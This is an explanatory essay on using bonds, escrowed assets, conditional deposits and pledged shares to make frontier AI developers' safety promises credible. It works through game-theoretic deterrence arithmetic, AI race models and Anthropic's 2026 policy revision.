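# Bonds, collateral and committed compute as guarantees of AI developers' safety promises

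## What does it mean to put an asset behind a safety promise?

A safety bond is money that an artificial intelligence (AI) company loses if it breaks a stated safety promise, and keeps or gets back if it does not. Shares, equipment or a block of computing power can also serve as the asset, as long as the company would lose something it would rather keep by breaking the promise. The idea is much older than AI, and the theory behind it comes mainly from economists and game theorists who wanted to know how people can rely on each other when no court or ruler will enforce their agreements.

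The developers of the most capable AI systems, often called frontier developers, already make many safety promises. These usually take the form of if-then commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment described in a 2024 primer. If a model turns out to have some dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and it will delay the model if they are not ready. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026). These policies began as voluntary promises with no asset attached.

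A safety promise is weak because the developer can benefit from it before having to keep it. The developer gains when others rely on its word, for example when a rival slows down or a regulator holds off writing a rule. It can then gain again by taking a shortcut, meaning that it skips or weakens the promised precaution to save time or money or to keep a lead. Game theorists model this as a Trust Game, in which one player decides whether to trust and the other then decides whether to honour or abuse that trust. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) uses this game to explain what pledges are for.

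In a hypothetical example, a developer asks a rival to hold back a release for three months while both companies test their models. If the rival refuses, neither gains anything. If the rival agrees and the developer keeps its word, each gains $300 million. If the rival agrees and the developer secretly skips its tests, the developer gains $500 million and the rival loses $400 million. Once the rival has held back, the developer earns an extra $200 million by cheating. The rival can work this out in advance, so it refuses. Each company then forgoes $300 million because the developer's promise wasn't credible, even if the developer meant to keep it.

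A developer needs to make a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because keeping it will be in the promiser's interest when the time comes. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) has an extreme example that Raub repeats. A kidnapper has second thoughts and would like to free her prisoner, but fears that he will go straight to the police. He would gladly promise silence, but nothing would hold him to the promise once he was free. Schelling suggests that the prisoner make himself more vulnerable, by confessing to a crime of his own or committing one in front of the kidnapper. Talking to the police would then ruin him too, so she can believe his promise and let him go.

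Reputation can sometimes serve the same purpose as a pledged asset. People have reason to keep their promises if they expect to deal with each other again or if their acquaintances gossip. Raub notes that this fails when someone has a "golden opportunity", a chance to cheat so profitable that later punishment cannot outweigh it. A developer would face such an opportunity if it believed that a few months' lead would decide the whole contest.

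### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's change to its own safety pledge is a useful case, partly because it involved no obvious bad faith. The company had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that it would stop if the safeguards were not ready. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped that language. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safeguards that the company plans to maintain whatever its competitors do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry. The company writes of the more ambitious safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

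Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it had a clear lead over every competitor, it would delay only for as long as it believed the lead was significant. If it had strong evidence that all its frontier competitors had contained the risk, it would delay until it matched them.

The company's main reason was a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers determine how fast the technology advances, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) added that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to establish that the risk was high. It also cited a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety rules,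 and safeguards that one company might be unable to put in place alone.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said in his own name that he wanted to remove a pressure he had felt under the old policy. A finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged the company to slow down or stop, at enormous cost. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think the company actually made unreasonable calls.

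According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe that it broke its commitments, and some now give no weight to any laboratory's safety promises. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it.

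Judging by the text alone, it is probably too strong to say that Anthropic "broke" its pledge. As Williams and Freund point out, the old policy had an escape clause from the start. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency"; the second version widened it to cover a competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. On balance, they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would not keep. But they had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would really pause, and that is what matters to a rival or a regulator. Karnofsky writes that he does not believe any frontier company will unilaterally pause or slow down by a significant amount because of a policy like this. If he is right, the pledge was never a credible commitment in Schelling's sense, whatever its wording, and Anthropic could withdraw it and lose only some trust.

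The company has kept making promises of the same kind. When its shares began trading in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Legal experts warned in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that pressure on the share price could cloud such decisions. Less than two weeks after the listing, Amodei announced a delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of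 new advanced models.

A developer may well act carefully with no money at stake, and a promise with no asset behind it can be sincere. But outsiders could not have known in October whether Anthropic would slow down in November, and since Anthropic chose the delay, it can also choose to end it.

A bond would have made the February rewrite cost the company money. It would also have made Karnofsky's problem worse, because a company that loses a fortune by declaring a threshold crossed has even more reason not to declare it. Whether a bond helps therefore depends largely on who decides that a threshold has been crossed.

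### The parts of the arrangement

Suppose the developer in the earlier example promises to release no model until an outside laboratory has finished its tests, and deposits $250 million with a bank. The $250 million is the asset and the bank is its holder. The trigger is the event, as the agreement defines it, that makes the developer forfeit the money. In this case it is a release before the laboratory signs off. An adjudicator, perhaps a panel of arbitrators, decides whether that event occurred. The agreement must also name a recipient for the forfeited asset, which might be the rival or a public fund, or else require the holder to destroy it.

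One party can fill several of these roles, but some combinations create conflicts of interest. A rival that holds the money, judges the case and keeps the proceeds has a strong incentive to find a breach. A developer that judges its own case would also be inclined to clear itself, and Anthropic was in roughly that position when it assessed its models against its own thresholds.

Four words for these arrangements are easy to mix up. They are best kept apart by example.

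- A bond is the general case of a sum at risk. Raub's example is an employee who agrees to repay part of his training costs if he quits early.
- Collateral is an asset that giver and receiver value about equally, such as gold that a borrower leaves with a lender.
- A hostage, in economics, is worth much to the giver and little to the holder. A family photograph left with a shopkeeper until the customer returns with the money would qualify.
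- Escrow is a form of custody: a third party keeps the asset and releases it only on stated conditions, as when a lawyer holds a house buyer's deposit until the sale goes through. Either gold or a photograph could sit in escrow.

Raub uses "hostage" for pledges of every sort, including cash. Parisi (2017) uses the narrower sense in *Ugly princess*, an entry in a dictionary of law and economics. The title comes from an example by the economist Oliver Williamson, in which a besieged king gives up the plainer of his two daughters as a hostage because her captors will be less tempted to keep her.

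A pledge can be more useful as a guarantee if it is useless to the person holding it. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* gives the example of a buyer who agrees to take delivery of rice in a month, and a seller who worries that he will back out. A cash deposit would discourage the buyer from backing out, but it would also tempt the seller to keep the deposit and sell the rice to someone else. If the buyer instead leaves his eldest son as a guest, the seller gains nothing by keeping the boy, and the buyer still has a strong reason to return and pay. A developer that deposits cash with a rival likewise risks the rival keeping it, and this risk is one source of blackmail.

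Hostages bring a difficulty of their own, and Friedman illustrates it from the English civil war of the twelfth century. John Marshal, a minor baron, held Newbury Castle against King Stephen. He offered to surrender if no relieving army came within three days, and Stephen accepted on condition that John hand over his second son, William. John used the truce to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen came back and threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had William's brother, and the hammer and anvil with which to forge more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to do it, and William lived to become regent of England. (The story comes from a biography of William that dates from after his death, decades after the siege, so the dialogue deserves some doubt.)

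Stephen had assumed that the boy was worth more to his father than the castle, but a pledge binds the giver only as far as the giver values it. Stephen had also made a threat that he did not want to carry out once the promise was broken and he had nothing left to gain. Parisi points out that a hostage often has no market price, so the receiver may struggle to find out how much the giver values it. Cash avoids this problem. A developer that pledged the only copy of a model it secretly planned to retire would be repeating John Marshal's trick.

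### What a pledge does

Raub and his co-authors distinguish three effects of a pledge, one of which is binding. In the example of the two companies, the developer's $250 million pledge has this effect. Forfeiting it would cut the developer's return from cheating from $500 million to $250 million, which is less than the $300 million from keeping the promise. The pledge works because it exceeds the $200 million gain from cheating, though it would have to be larger if cheating might go undetected.

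If the agreement names the rival as recipient, the bond also compensates the rival for a broken promise. Its loss falls from $400 million to $150 million, so it risks less by trusting. In Raub's model, this compensation matters most when things can go wrong even though the other side behaves well. It can hardly matter for the worst harms from AI, because no plausible deposit would make up for a catastrophe. In those cases, a bond is useful only if it prevents the shortcut.

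The remaining effect is signalling, since a developer's willingness to post the pledge may reveal whether it is reliable. Raub finds that this works only if posting costs a reliable party less than it costs an unreliable one.

The effects do not always occur together. An employee who agrees to repay his training costs if he leaves has a reason to stay, and his employer is compensated if he goes. If he instead buys a house next to the office, the employer gets nothing when he leaves, but the purchase still gives him a reason to stay and suggests that he has no other offer in view.

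### Why the asset goes in first

Victims can sue a developer that breaks its safety promise and causes harm, but that threat can be too weak to replace a pledged asset. The law-and-economics scholar Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a firm cannot pay out more than it has, so it has little reason to care about the part of a possible harm that exceeds its assets.

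Suppose a firm has $1 billion in assets and a model that could cause $10 billion of damage. Testing costs $100 million and cuts the chance of that damage from 5% to 1%. The expected damage falls from $500 million to $100 million, so for society the tests are clearly worth the cost. But the firm can lose only its $1 billion, so its own expected loss falls from $50 million to $10 million. A firm that cares only about money will not spend $100 million on tests to save $40 million.

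Frontier developers can be far richer than this. Anthropic ended its first day of trading with a market value of $1.75 trillion, the Los Angeles Times reported, and could presumably pay for most ordinary accidents. But in its prospectus, quoted by NPR, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to society" from advanced AI. No company could pay for a harm of that size, and there might be no court left to hear the claim. Market value is also a poor reserve for compensating victims, because news of the accident would probably make the share price collapse.

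Now suppose the smaller firm posts a $150 million bond beforehand, which it forfeits if it skips the tests. It still could not pay for the accident, but skipping the tests now saves $100 million and immediately costs $150 million, whether or not an accident follows, provided that the adjudicator notices. The firm also cannot spend the money in the meantime or pay it out to shareholders. A lawsuit can recover only what the firm has left after the harm, whereas the firm can lose the bond as soon as it skips the tests, while there is still time to run them.

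## How large must a bond be to stop a developer from taking a shortcut?

A bond slightly larger than the gain from cheating is enough only if the adjudicator never makes a mistake. A real adjudicator will miss some violations and will occasionally take the bond from a developer that kept its promise. Both errors increase the bond the developer must post.

The calculation needs four quantities. G is the developer's gain from the shortcut, minus any losses the shortcut would cause it even without a bond, such as lost business from customers who find out. B is the size of the bond, d is the chance that a real violation leads to forfeiture, and f is the chance of a false forfeiture, in which the developer loses the bond despite keeping its promise.

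A developer that takes the shortcut gains G and loses dB on average. A developer that keeps its promise gains nothing extra and still loses fB on average. Keeping the promise is therefore at least as good as breaking it when

(d − f)B ≥ G.

In the earlier example, G was $200 million. If d is 0.6 and f is 0.05, the bond must be at least $200 million divided by 0.55, or about $364 million. An honest developer then expects to lose about $18 million and a cheating one about $218 million, a difference equal to G. The $250 million pledge in that example would no longer be enough, because it would make cheating only about $138 million more expensive than honesty.

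| Chance that a violation costs the bond (d) | Chance of a false forfeiture (f) | Smallest sufficient bond | Average loss of an honest developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | $200m | $0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | $333m | $0 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | $364m | $18m |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | $500m | $100m |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | $1,000m | $400m |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | $800m | $40m |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | $4,000m | $200m |

The necessary bond grows without limit as d falls towards f. When the two are equal, a developer is just as likely to lose its bond whether it cheats or not, so no amount can deter it. A stricter adjudicator doesn't necessarily help. If a lower standard of proof raises both d and f by 0.1, the necessary bond stays at $364 million, while the honest developer's average loss triples to about $55 million.

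False forfeitures can also stop the developer from posting a bond at all. It will post one only if the benefit of being trusted exceeds fB plus the carrying cost, which is the cost of keeping an asset pledged even if it is returned in full. In the earlier example, trust was worth $300 million to the developer. With d at 0.6 and f at 0.4, it would expect to forfeit $400 million even if it kept its word, so it would do better not to post the bond.

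Economists have long studied the same trade-off for fines. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, survey how the probability and size of sanctions deter offenders, and treat mistakes as one extension of the theory. A familiar rule sets the fine at the harm done divided by the chance of punishment. For a catastrophe, that rule gives a sum nobody could pay. The bond above depends instead on the developer's gain, which can be far smaller than the harm. But someone has to estimate that gain, and the developer knows it best. If the true gain is $300 million and everyone else believes it is $200 million, a $364 million bond still leaves cheating profitable. Sizing the bond for the top of the plausible range of gains is safer.

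Polinsky and Shavell's survey also covers marginal deterrence, the idea that an offender should always have something left to lose by doing worse. A developer that forfeits its whole bond for filing a test report late has no more money to lose by skipping the next tests. Small breaches should therefore cost only part of the bond.

### Adding a rival

So far G has been fixed, but the gain from a shortcut depends on what competitors do. Suppose two developers each choose between working safely and taking the shortcut. The table gives their payoffs in millions of dollars, with the developer's payoff first and its rival's second.

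| No bonds | Rival is safe | Rival takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 100, 100 | −50, 300 |
| **Developer takes the shortcut** | 300, −50 | 20, 20 |

If the rival stays safe, the developer can earn 300 instead of 100 by taking the shortcut. If the rival takes the shortcut, the developer earns 20 by doing the same and loses 50 by staying safe. Each developer does better with the shortcut whatever the other does, so both take it and earn 20 each, when they could have earned 100 each by staying safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

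Now suppose each developer posts a $400 million bond, with d still at 0.6 and f at 0.05. On average, a developer forfeits $20 million by mistake if it works safely and $240 million if it takes the shortcut.

| Both post $400m | Rival is safe | Rival takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 80, 80 | −70, 60 |
| **Developer takes the shortcut** | 60, −70 | −220, −220 |

Each developer now does better by choosing safety, whatever its rival does. It gets 80 rather than 60 if the rival is safe, and −70 rather than −220 if the rival is not. Both developers end up with 80, which is less than the 100 they would each get with a perfect adjudicator but much more than 20.

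A developer is most tempted to take the shortcut when its rival is safe. The shortcut is then worth 200, so the bond has to be at least $364 million. If the rival cuts corners, the shortcut is worth only 70, and a bond of $127 million would remove the temptation.

If only one developer posts a bond, the bond gives it a reason to stay safe, but its rival still prefers the shortcut and gets 300. The careful developer gets −70, compared with 20 if nobody had posted a bond. Anthropic gave this same collective action problem as its reason for dropping its unilateral pledge, and attaching money to the pledge makes the problem worse.

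### Posting only if the others post

One answer is to make each bond conditional on the others. Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, designed such a mechanism for problems like climate change, where no common authority can punish those who don't contribute. Each player first decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If everyone pays, each player gets its deposit back only if it then does its agreed share. If anyone fails to pay, the institution refunds all the deposits and the players carry on without them.

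With this rule, a developer in the table risks nothing by offering to post a bond. If the rival refuses, the developer gets its $400 million back and earns 20, the same as if it hadn't offered. If the rival accepts, the developer earns 80.

In Gerber and Wichardt's own model, players can contribute any amount to a shared good, and the deposit must exceed a player's net gain from contributing nothing. Suppose four developers each owe $100 million to a joint testing laboratory, and every dollar spent on it is worth 40 cents to each of them. If all contribute, each pays $100 million and gets $160 million of benefit. A developer that withholds its share saves $100 million but loses $40 million of benefit, for a net gain of $60 million. A deposit of slightly more than $60 million removes the incentive to withhold, assuming the institution makes no mistakes.

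Each developer would therefore need about $160 million on hand to cover both the contribution and the deposit. Gerber and Wichardt point out that an ambitious target can fail because the players can't afford both, and they suggest working in steps. In the laboratory example, a developer with $130 million could contribute $50 million against a $30 million deposit, get the deposit back, and repeat. For AI, this would mean a separate bond for each round of tests or each release, with the money returned before the next one. This works only if a developer can't win the whole race by taking a shortcut in one round.

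The mechanism doesn't guarantee that anyone will post a deposit. If each developer expects the other to refuse, neither gains by offering. If the holder also keeps 1% of every deposit as an administrative fee, a developer that offers alone gets 16 instead of 20, so it does better to refuse if the other refuses. Gerber and Wichardt find exactly two stable outcomes with a fee, one in which everybody pays the deposit and one in which nobody does. Developers would still have to talk to each other, or a government would have to convene them, to reach the better one.

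Requiring every developer to take part also gives the least willing one a veto. International agreements often avoid this with a minimum-participation rule, which brings a treaty into effect once enough parties have joined. Most global treaties can take effect without all of the negotiating countries, according to *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (2024). With five developers, for example, the bonds might take effect once four had posted them. If only four post, any withdrawal would end the arrangement, so each has a reason to stay. The fifth can still take shortcuts while the others are careful. The minimum has to be high enough that the members remain better off despite that outsider, and with only two developers it has to be two.

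Counting companies may be the wrong measure, since one outsider with a huge amount of computing power matters more than several small ones. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) is inspired by the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which American states promise to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote once the member states hold a majority of all electors. AI bonds could similarly take effect once the developers posting them controlled, say, 90% of the computing power used for frontier training. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors once they have all contained the risk already has a condition of this general type, but no asset backs it.

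### Do developers want to be held back?

Conditional posting works in the example because both developers prefer 80 to 20. Whether real developers would all gain from mutual caution depends on how much of the danger falls on them.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of public institutions, rises at a fixed rate that is slower than full speed. Once the more advanced company passes the threshold, both face a risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The companies care only about profit and have no contract with each other.

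When the risk of disaster is low, the stable outcome is for both companies to race. When it is high, both hold back out of self-interest, because each would lose its future profits in a disaster. In between, either outcome can persist, depending on what each company expects the other to do. A bond would be most useful in this middle range, where it could give each company the assurance it needs to slow down. It would add little when the risk is high, at least if both companies saw the danger clearly.

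The companies may jointly prefer racing to holding back even when the risk is high. In the simplest version of the model, the risk is constant whenever capabilities are above the threshold. Keeping pace with safety is then more profitable for the pair than racing only if the annual risk exceeds (1 − g) times the growth rate of their profits when both race, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full development speed. If racing makes profits grow by 20% a year and safety advances at half of full speed, the risk has to exceed about 10% a year. At 5% a year, both companies would still rather race, and neither would want even a conditional bond. A regulator might have to require the bond, because the companies' calculation leaves out losses that society would bear.

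Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that keep new capabilities private until they deploy them. The longer a company does this, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is to sustain restraint. Secrecy would also make violations harder to catch, so it can both increase G and reduce d. If G rose from $200 million to $300 million and d fell from 0.6 to 0.4, the necessary bond would grow from $364 million to $857 million.

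### The evolutionary race models

The computer scientist The Anh Han and various co-authors model the same race differently, using evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than work out the best move in advance. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the basic race, and *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) added agreements and punishments.

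In the 2021 model, two developers race to complete 100 steps. In each round, a developer chooses either SAFE, which costs 1 unit and moves it one step, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and moves it 1.5 steps. Product sales bring in 4 units per round, which the developers share in proportion to their speed. The winner gets 10,000 units, or each gets half if they tie. A developer that ignores safety throughout risks a disaster that wipes out everything it earned.

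Averaged over the rounds, two SAFE players get 51 units each, and two UNSAFE players get 77 each if there is no disaster. When a SAFE player meets an UNSAFE player, the UNSAFE player gets about 152 and the SAFE player gets 0.6. The outcome depends on the risk of disaster.

- Below about 33%, two UNSAFE players do better on average than two SAFE players, and UNSAFE play spreads.
- Between about 33% and 78%, two SAFE players do better than two UNSAFE players, but UNSAFE play still tends to spread because it wins against SAFE play. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone.
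- Above about 78%, SAFE play spreads without any help.

In the model, punishing UNSAFE play slows the offender down and may also slow the player that imposes the punishment. When all UNSAFE play was punished, and punishment slowed the offender a lot and the punisher only a little, SAFE play became common in the dilemma zone but also in much of the low-risk zone, where the players would have earned more by taking risks. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by punishing only when the risk is high, but it would need to know the risk early in a technology's development, when there is little evidence.

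Their alternative is a voluntary agreement. Before the race, each player can offer to commit to SAFE play, and the agreement holds only if both accept. The other player or an outside institution can punish a player who accepts and then plays UNSAFE, but a player who refuses can take risks without punishment. One strategy, which is close to conditional posting, is to accept, keep the promise if the other player accepts too, play UNSAFE if it refuses, and punish cheats.

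The strategy became the most common one in the lower part of the dilemma zone. At a 50% risk of disaster, two players who use it earn 51 each, whereas a player who refuses to commit averages only 38.5 against one of them, since both then play UNSAFE. At a 20% risk the refuser averages 61.6, so refusing spreads and over-regulation disappears. The agreement therefore restrains players in the right cases, by the model's own standard, without anyone having to estimate the risk for a regulator.

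How well it worked depended on the punishment. In one version, punishing a cheat slowed the punisher by 0.3 units and the cheat by 1 unit. The cheat's speed fell from 1.5 to 0.5 while the punisher still moved at 0.7, so the punisher pulled ahead. In another version, both slowed by 1 unit, which stopped the punisher completely. Some cheats then survived, though there was still less UNSAFE play in the dilemma zone than with punishment alone. Punishment by outside institutions produced a similar pattern, and it worked less well in the dilemma zone when it was weaker.

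*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) includes a chance that the market finds out about UNSAFE play. A developer that is found out loses its sales for that round but can still win the prize. In the 100-step race, if the market catches a lone UNSAFE player half the time, its average payoff falls only from 152.4 to 151.2 units, before allowing for disasters. In a race of a million steps, the prize is worth almost nothing per round, so the lost sales matter much more. A bond based on a developer's ordinary sales could likewise be far too small if the developer is competing for a much larger prize.

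Cimpeanu and colleagues also varied which players competed with each other. UNSAFE play became much less common when a few players had many more connections than the rest, but arranging players in a regular grid made little difference. They suggest that regulators could influence the whole population through a small number of well-connected players. This is encouraging if only the leading developers post a bond, though the simulated networks had about 1,000 players and there are perhaps a dozen developers at the AI frontier.

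These models are better evidence for the form of an agreement than for the size of a bond. Their punishments take away speed, which is closer to taking away computing power than cash, so the 2021 model can't produce a figure in dollars. That model also has no false punishments. Real developers are few enough to negotiate with each other, and they can change course without copying a competitor.

The claim about over-regulation needs care because the 2021 model's measure of social welfare excludes victims outside the race. In the model, a disaster destroys the earnings of the developer that took the risk, so a 30% chance of disaster can count as a case for less caution. This may be reasonable for a failed product, but not for a pandemic. Han, Pereira and colleagues compared personal with collective disaster risks in their supporting analysis, but the 2021 results on voluntary agreements assume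 personal risk.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects more broadly to work of this kind because most existing models assume a winner-takes-all arms race and neglect the social context of AI development. If several developers can prosper at once, a developer gains less from a shortcut, so a smaller bond is enough to deter it.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairing online participants as competing companies. Unsafe development was faster and paid more in each round, but it increased the chance of a setback that wiped out a winner's earnings. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

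The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Attitudes to risk didn't predict unsafe play either. In a later analysis of 338 participants, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a participant would play unsafely next, if the participant had just played safely and the two were level. Participants who had fallen behind also seemed more inclined to take risks, although the statistical support for this was weaker.

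This fits poorly with the deterrence condition, which treats every increase in the expected penalty as an equal step towards good behaviour. It suggests that assurance about the rival may matter as much as the size of the penalty, which favours conditional posting. But the results about opponents came from exploratory analysis, and nobody in the experiment posted a bond. A company with lawyers and a finance department would probably also calculate more carefully than people playing for small sums online.

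### When the prize grows

A bond that is large enough today can soon be too small. If G starts at $200 million and doubles every year, it reaches $1.6 billion after three years. With the same adjudicator, the necessary bond grows from $364 million to about $2.9 billion. The $400 million bond in the table covers gains of up to $220 million, so it would be too small after about seven weeks.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe an extreme version of this for states, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of their more speculative options is that the United States place money, assets or computing power in escrow and lose them if it broke the promise. They see two obstacles to any such promise, which they call the power shift and the type shift.

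In a power shift, the country that has to keep the promise is much stronger and richer than it was when it made it. A sum that is painful today could be trivial once AI had transformed the country's economy, and the country could gain enormously by breaking the promise. A stake large enough to deter it might be politically impossible to post. A type shift is a change in the country's intentions, which can happen because new people take office or because power changes the people who hold it.

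Patell and Guest don't think this makes every stake useless. Adversaries may already doubt that AI can deliver such dominance, or that the United States would want to use it against them, so the stake has to shift their beliefs by less. But a stake that was large enough when posted may become too small if the promiser later learns more about its own prospects. A developer that posts a bond when a shortcut has a 1% chance of winning $100 billion has an expected gain of $1 billion from taking it. If private tests then raise the chance to 20%, the expected gain rises to $20 billion, and the bond its rivals accepted is far too small.

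How much of this applies to companies depends on what they could gain from the shortcut. A company usually operates under a government that can fine it, seize its equipment or prosecute its managers. If the gain is a few months of extra sales, some bond will exceed it. The company's wealth is also likely to grow with the gain, so if the bond is too small in three years, it may still be easy to enlarge. The full power-shift argument applies if a developer expects its lead to put it beyond its government's reach, or if that government takes control of the lead. No bond would then be large enough, because the developer might not need money or might be able to take the bond back.

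The type shift applies more directly to companies. Boards, owners and chief executives change, and Anthropic rewrote its pledge within three years of publishing it. A bond handles these changes better than a statement of intent, because forfeiting it would cost the company as much under a new chief executive as under the old one. But the bond has to be large enough to deter the least scrupulous management that might plausibly take over, and that could be much larger than the current managers need.

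### Comparing the bond with what a developer is worth

A bond of $364 million would be about 0.02% of Anthropic's first-day market value of $1.75 trillion, and a bond of $2.9 billion would be about 0.17%. A hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would take in $2.9 billion in about three weeks. The largest developers could afford bonds of this size, though perhaps a smaller competitor could not.

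The $200 million gain behind these figures is only an illustration, and it may be far too low for a company of this size. If a shortcut raised Anthropic's value by 5%, G would be $87.5 billion, and with the same adjudicator the bond would have to be about $159 billion. Even if the company were worth many times that, it would struggle to leave that much cash with a third party while also paying for data centres.

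The same arithmetic limits the gains a bond can deter. A company can't post more than it is worth, and with d − f at 0.55, a bond equal to its entire value deters only gains of up to 55% of that value. If d falls to 0.3, the limit is 25%. No cash bond a developer could afford would therefore deter it from a shortcut that it believes will double its value. Raub's "golden opportunity" to cheat can defeat a bond just as it defeats a reputation.

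### Bonds that rise over time

The simplest response to a growing prize is to increase the bond over time, which Patell and Guest mention as a possibility for states. If the parties adjust the bond once a year and G doubles every year, each payment has to make the total bond large enough to cover the gain at the end of the coming year. The developer in the example would have to post $727 million at the start and then double the total every year.

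The developer might refuse to make the next payment. The agreement can treat a missed payment as a violation, which is easy to prove because the holder knows whether the money arrived. The developer must then either add money that it can get back or certainly lose what it has already posted.

*Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a scheme can work in theory. Players repeat a prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds. Without deposits, nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has one in the round before, and so on back to the start. In the scheme, each player can pay a deposit to a neutral intermediary after each round. The intermediary returns the total at the end unless the player cheated or missed a payment. The accumulated deposits give everyone a reason to cooperate in the last round, which restores cooperation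 in the earlier ones. In many versions of the game, two or three rounds are enough.

Players don't have to bind themselves at the start, because each payment is in their interest. Late deposits are also cheaper, since players can use their money for longer. But Salizzoni and colleagues note that a scheme with a margin for error needs more money earlier. They recommend early deposits for international agreements, where the main danger is that a party withdraws soon after joining. A race in which one early breakthrough could settle the outcome has the same problem.

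Their general proof also needs an upper limit on what a player can gain by cheating once. If the gain doubles every year indefinitely, small regular payments will eventually fall behind it. In the version where no payment may exceed what the player earns in that round, the scheme depends on the player's income keeping up with the gain from cheating. That is doubtful for a developer that spends heavily now in the hope of dominating a market later.

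### Pledging the developer's own shares

Patell and Guest suggest that a state might pledge things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts. The closest equivalent for a company may be its own shares. If the shortcut succeeds, a pledged 10% stake grows in value with the company, while a cash bond stays at the same dollar amount.

Suppose the developer agrees that, if it breaks its promise, it will issue new shares that give a public fund a fixed percentage of the company. To deter a shortcut that raises the company's value by 5%, the stake must be about 8.6%, slightly less than the cash bond required, which is 9.1% of the company's value. To deter a shortcut that doubles the company's value, a cash bond would have to be 182% of its original value, which is impossible, but a stake of 87% would be enough. That is still an extraordinary amount to promise, and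 even pledging the whole company would not deter a shortcut that raises its value by more than about 138%.

The deterrent depends on who receives the shares. If the company cancelled shares that its founders had pledged, the founders would lose money, but the other shareholders would own more of the company and so have a financial reason to welcome the violation. If the company instead issued new shares to an outside fund, the violation would reduce the value of every existing shareholder's holdings.

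The fund would then own part of a company that had just broken its safety promise, and would profit if the shortcut succeeded, so it should have no say in deciding whether a violation occurred. Pledged shares are also worth least after a visible failure. If the shortcut causes an accident and the share price falls by 80%, the forfeited stake is worth only a fifth of what it was when the developer pledged it. The developer loses heavily in that case anyway because its own value falls, but the public fund receives very little.

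## Why do costs that cannot be recovered limit these commitments?

A developer could try to earn trust without a bond by spending heavily on safety. Suppose it builds an $80 million laboratory for testing its models and cites the expense as proof that it is serious. The $80 million is a sunk cost, meaning that the developer cannot recover it however it behaves later. Having spent the money therefore does not stop the developer from ignoring the laboratory's findings.

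Bonds involve unrecoverable costs too. A developer pays the carrying cost even if it gets its whole deposit back, and this can discourage it from posting a bond.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

The distinction between spending money and putting it at risk is familiar from the study of war. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) examined how a national leader can convince other states that he is serious. The leader can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops, or tie his hands by arranging to suffer later if he doesn't follow through. A public vow ties his hands if voters would punish him for breaking it.

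In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. On average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. A leader who ties his hands loses nothing if he keeps his word, but he suffers for backing down even when that would be wise. A bond carries a milder form of the same risk. If a developer has promised to release nothing without an outside laboratory's approval, it would forfeit its money for rushing out an urgent security fix, unless the agreement makes an exception.

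Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clearing up a confusion between commitment and signalling. Tying a leader's hands can change what he will want to do later, while a sunk cost can only give others information about what he wanted all along.

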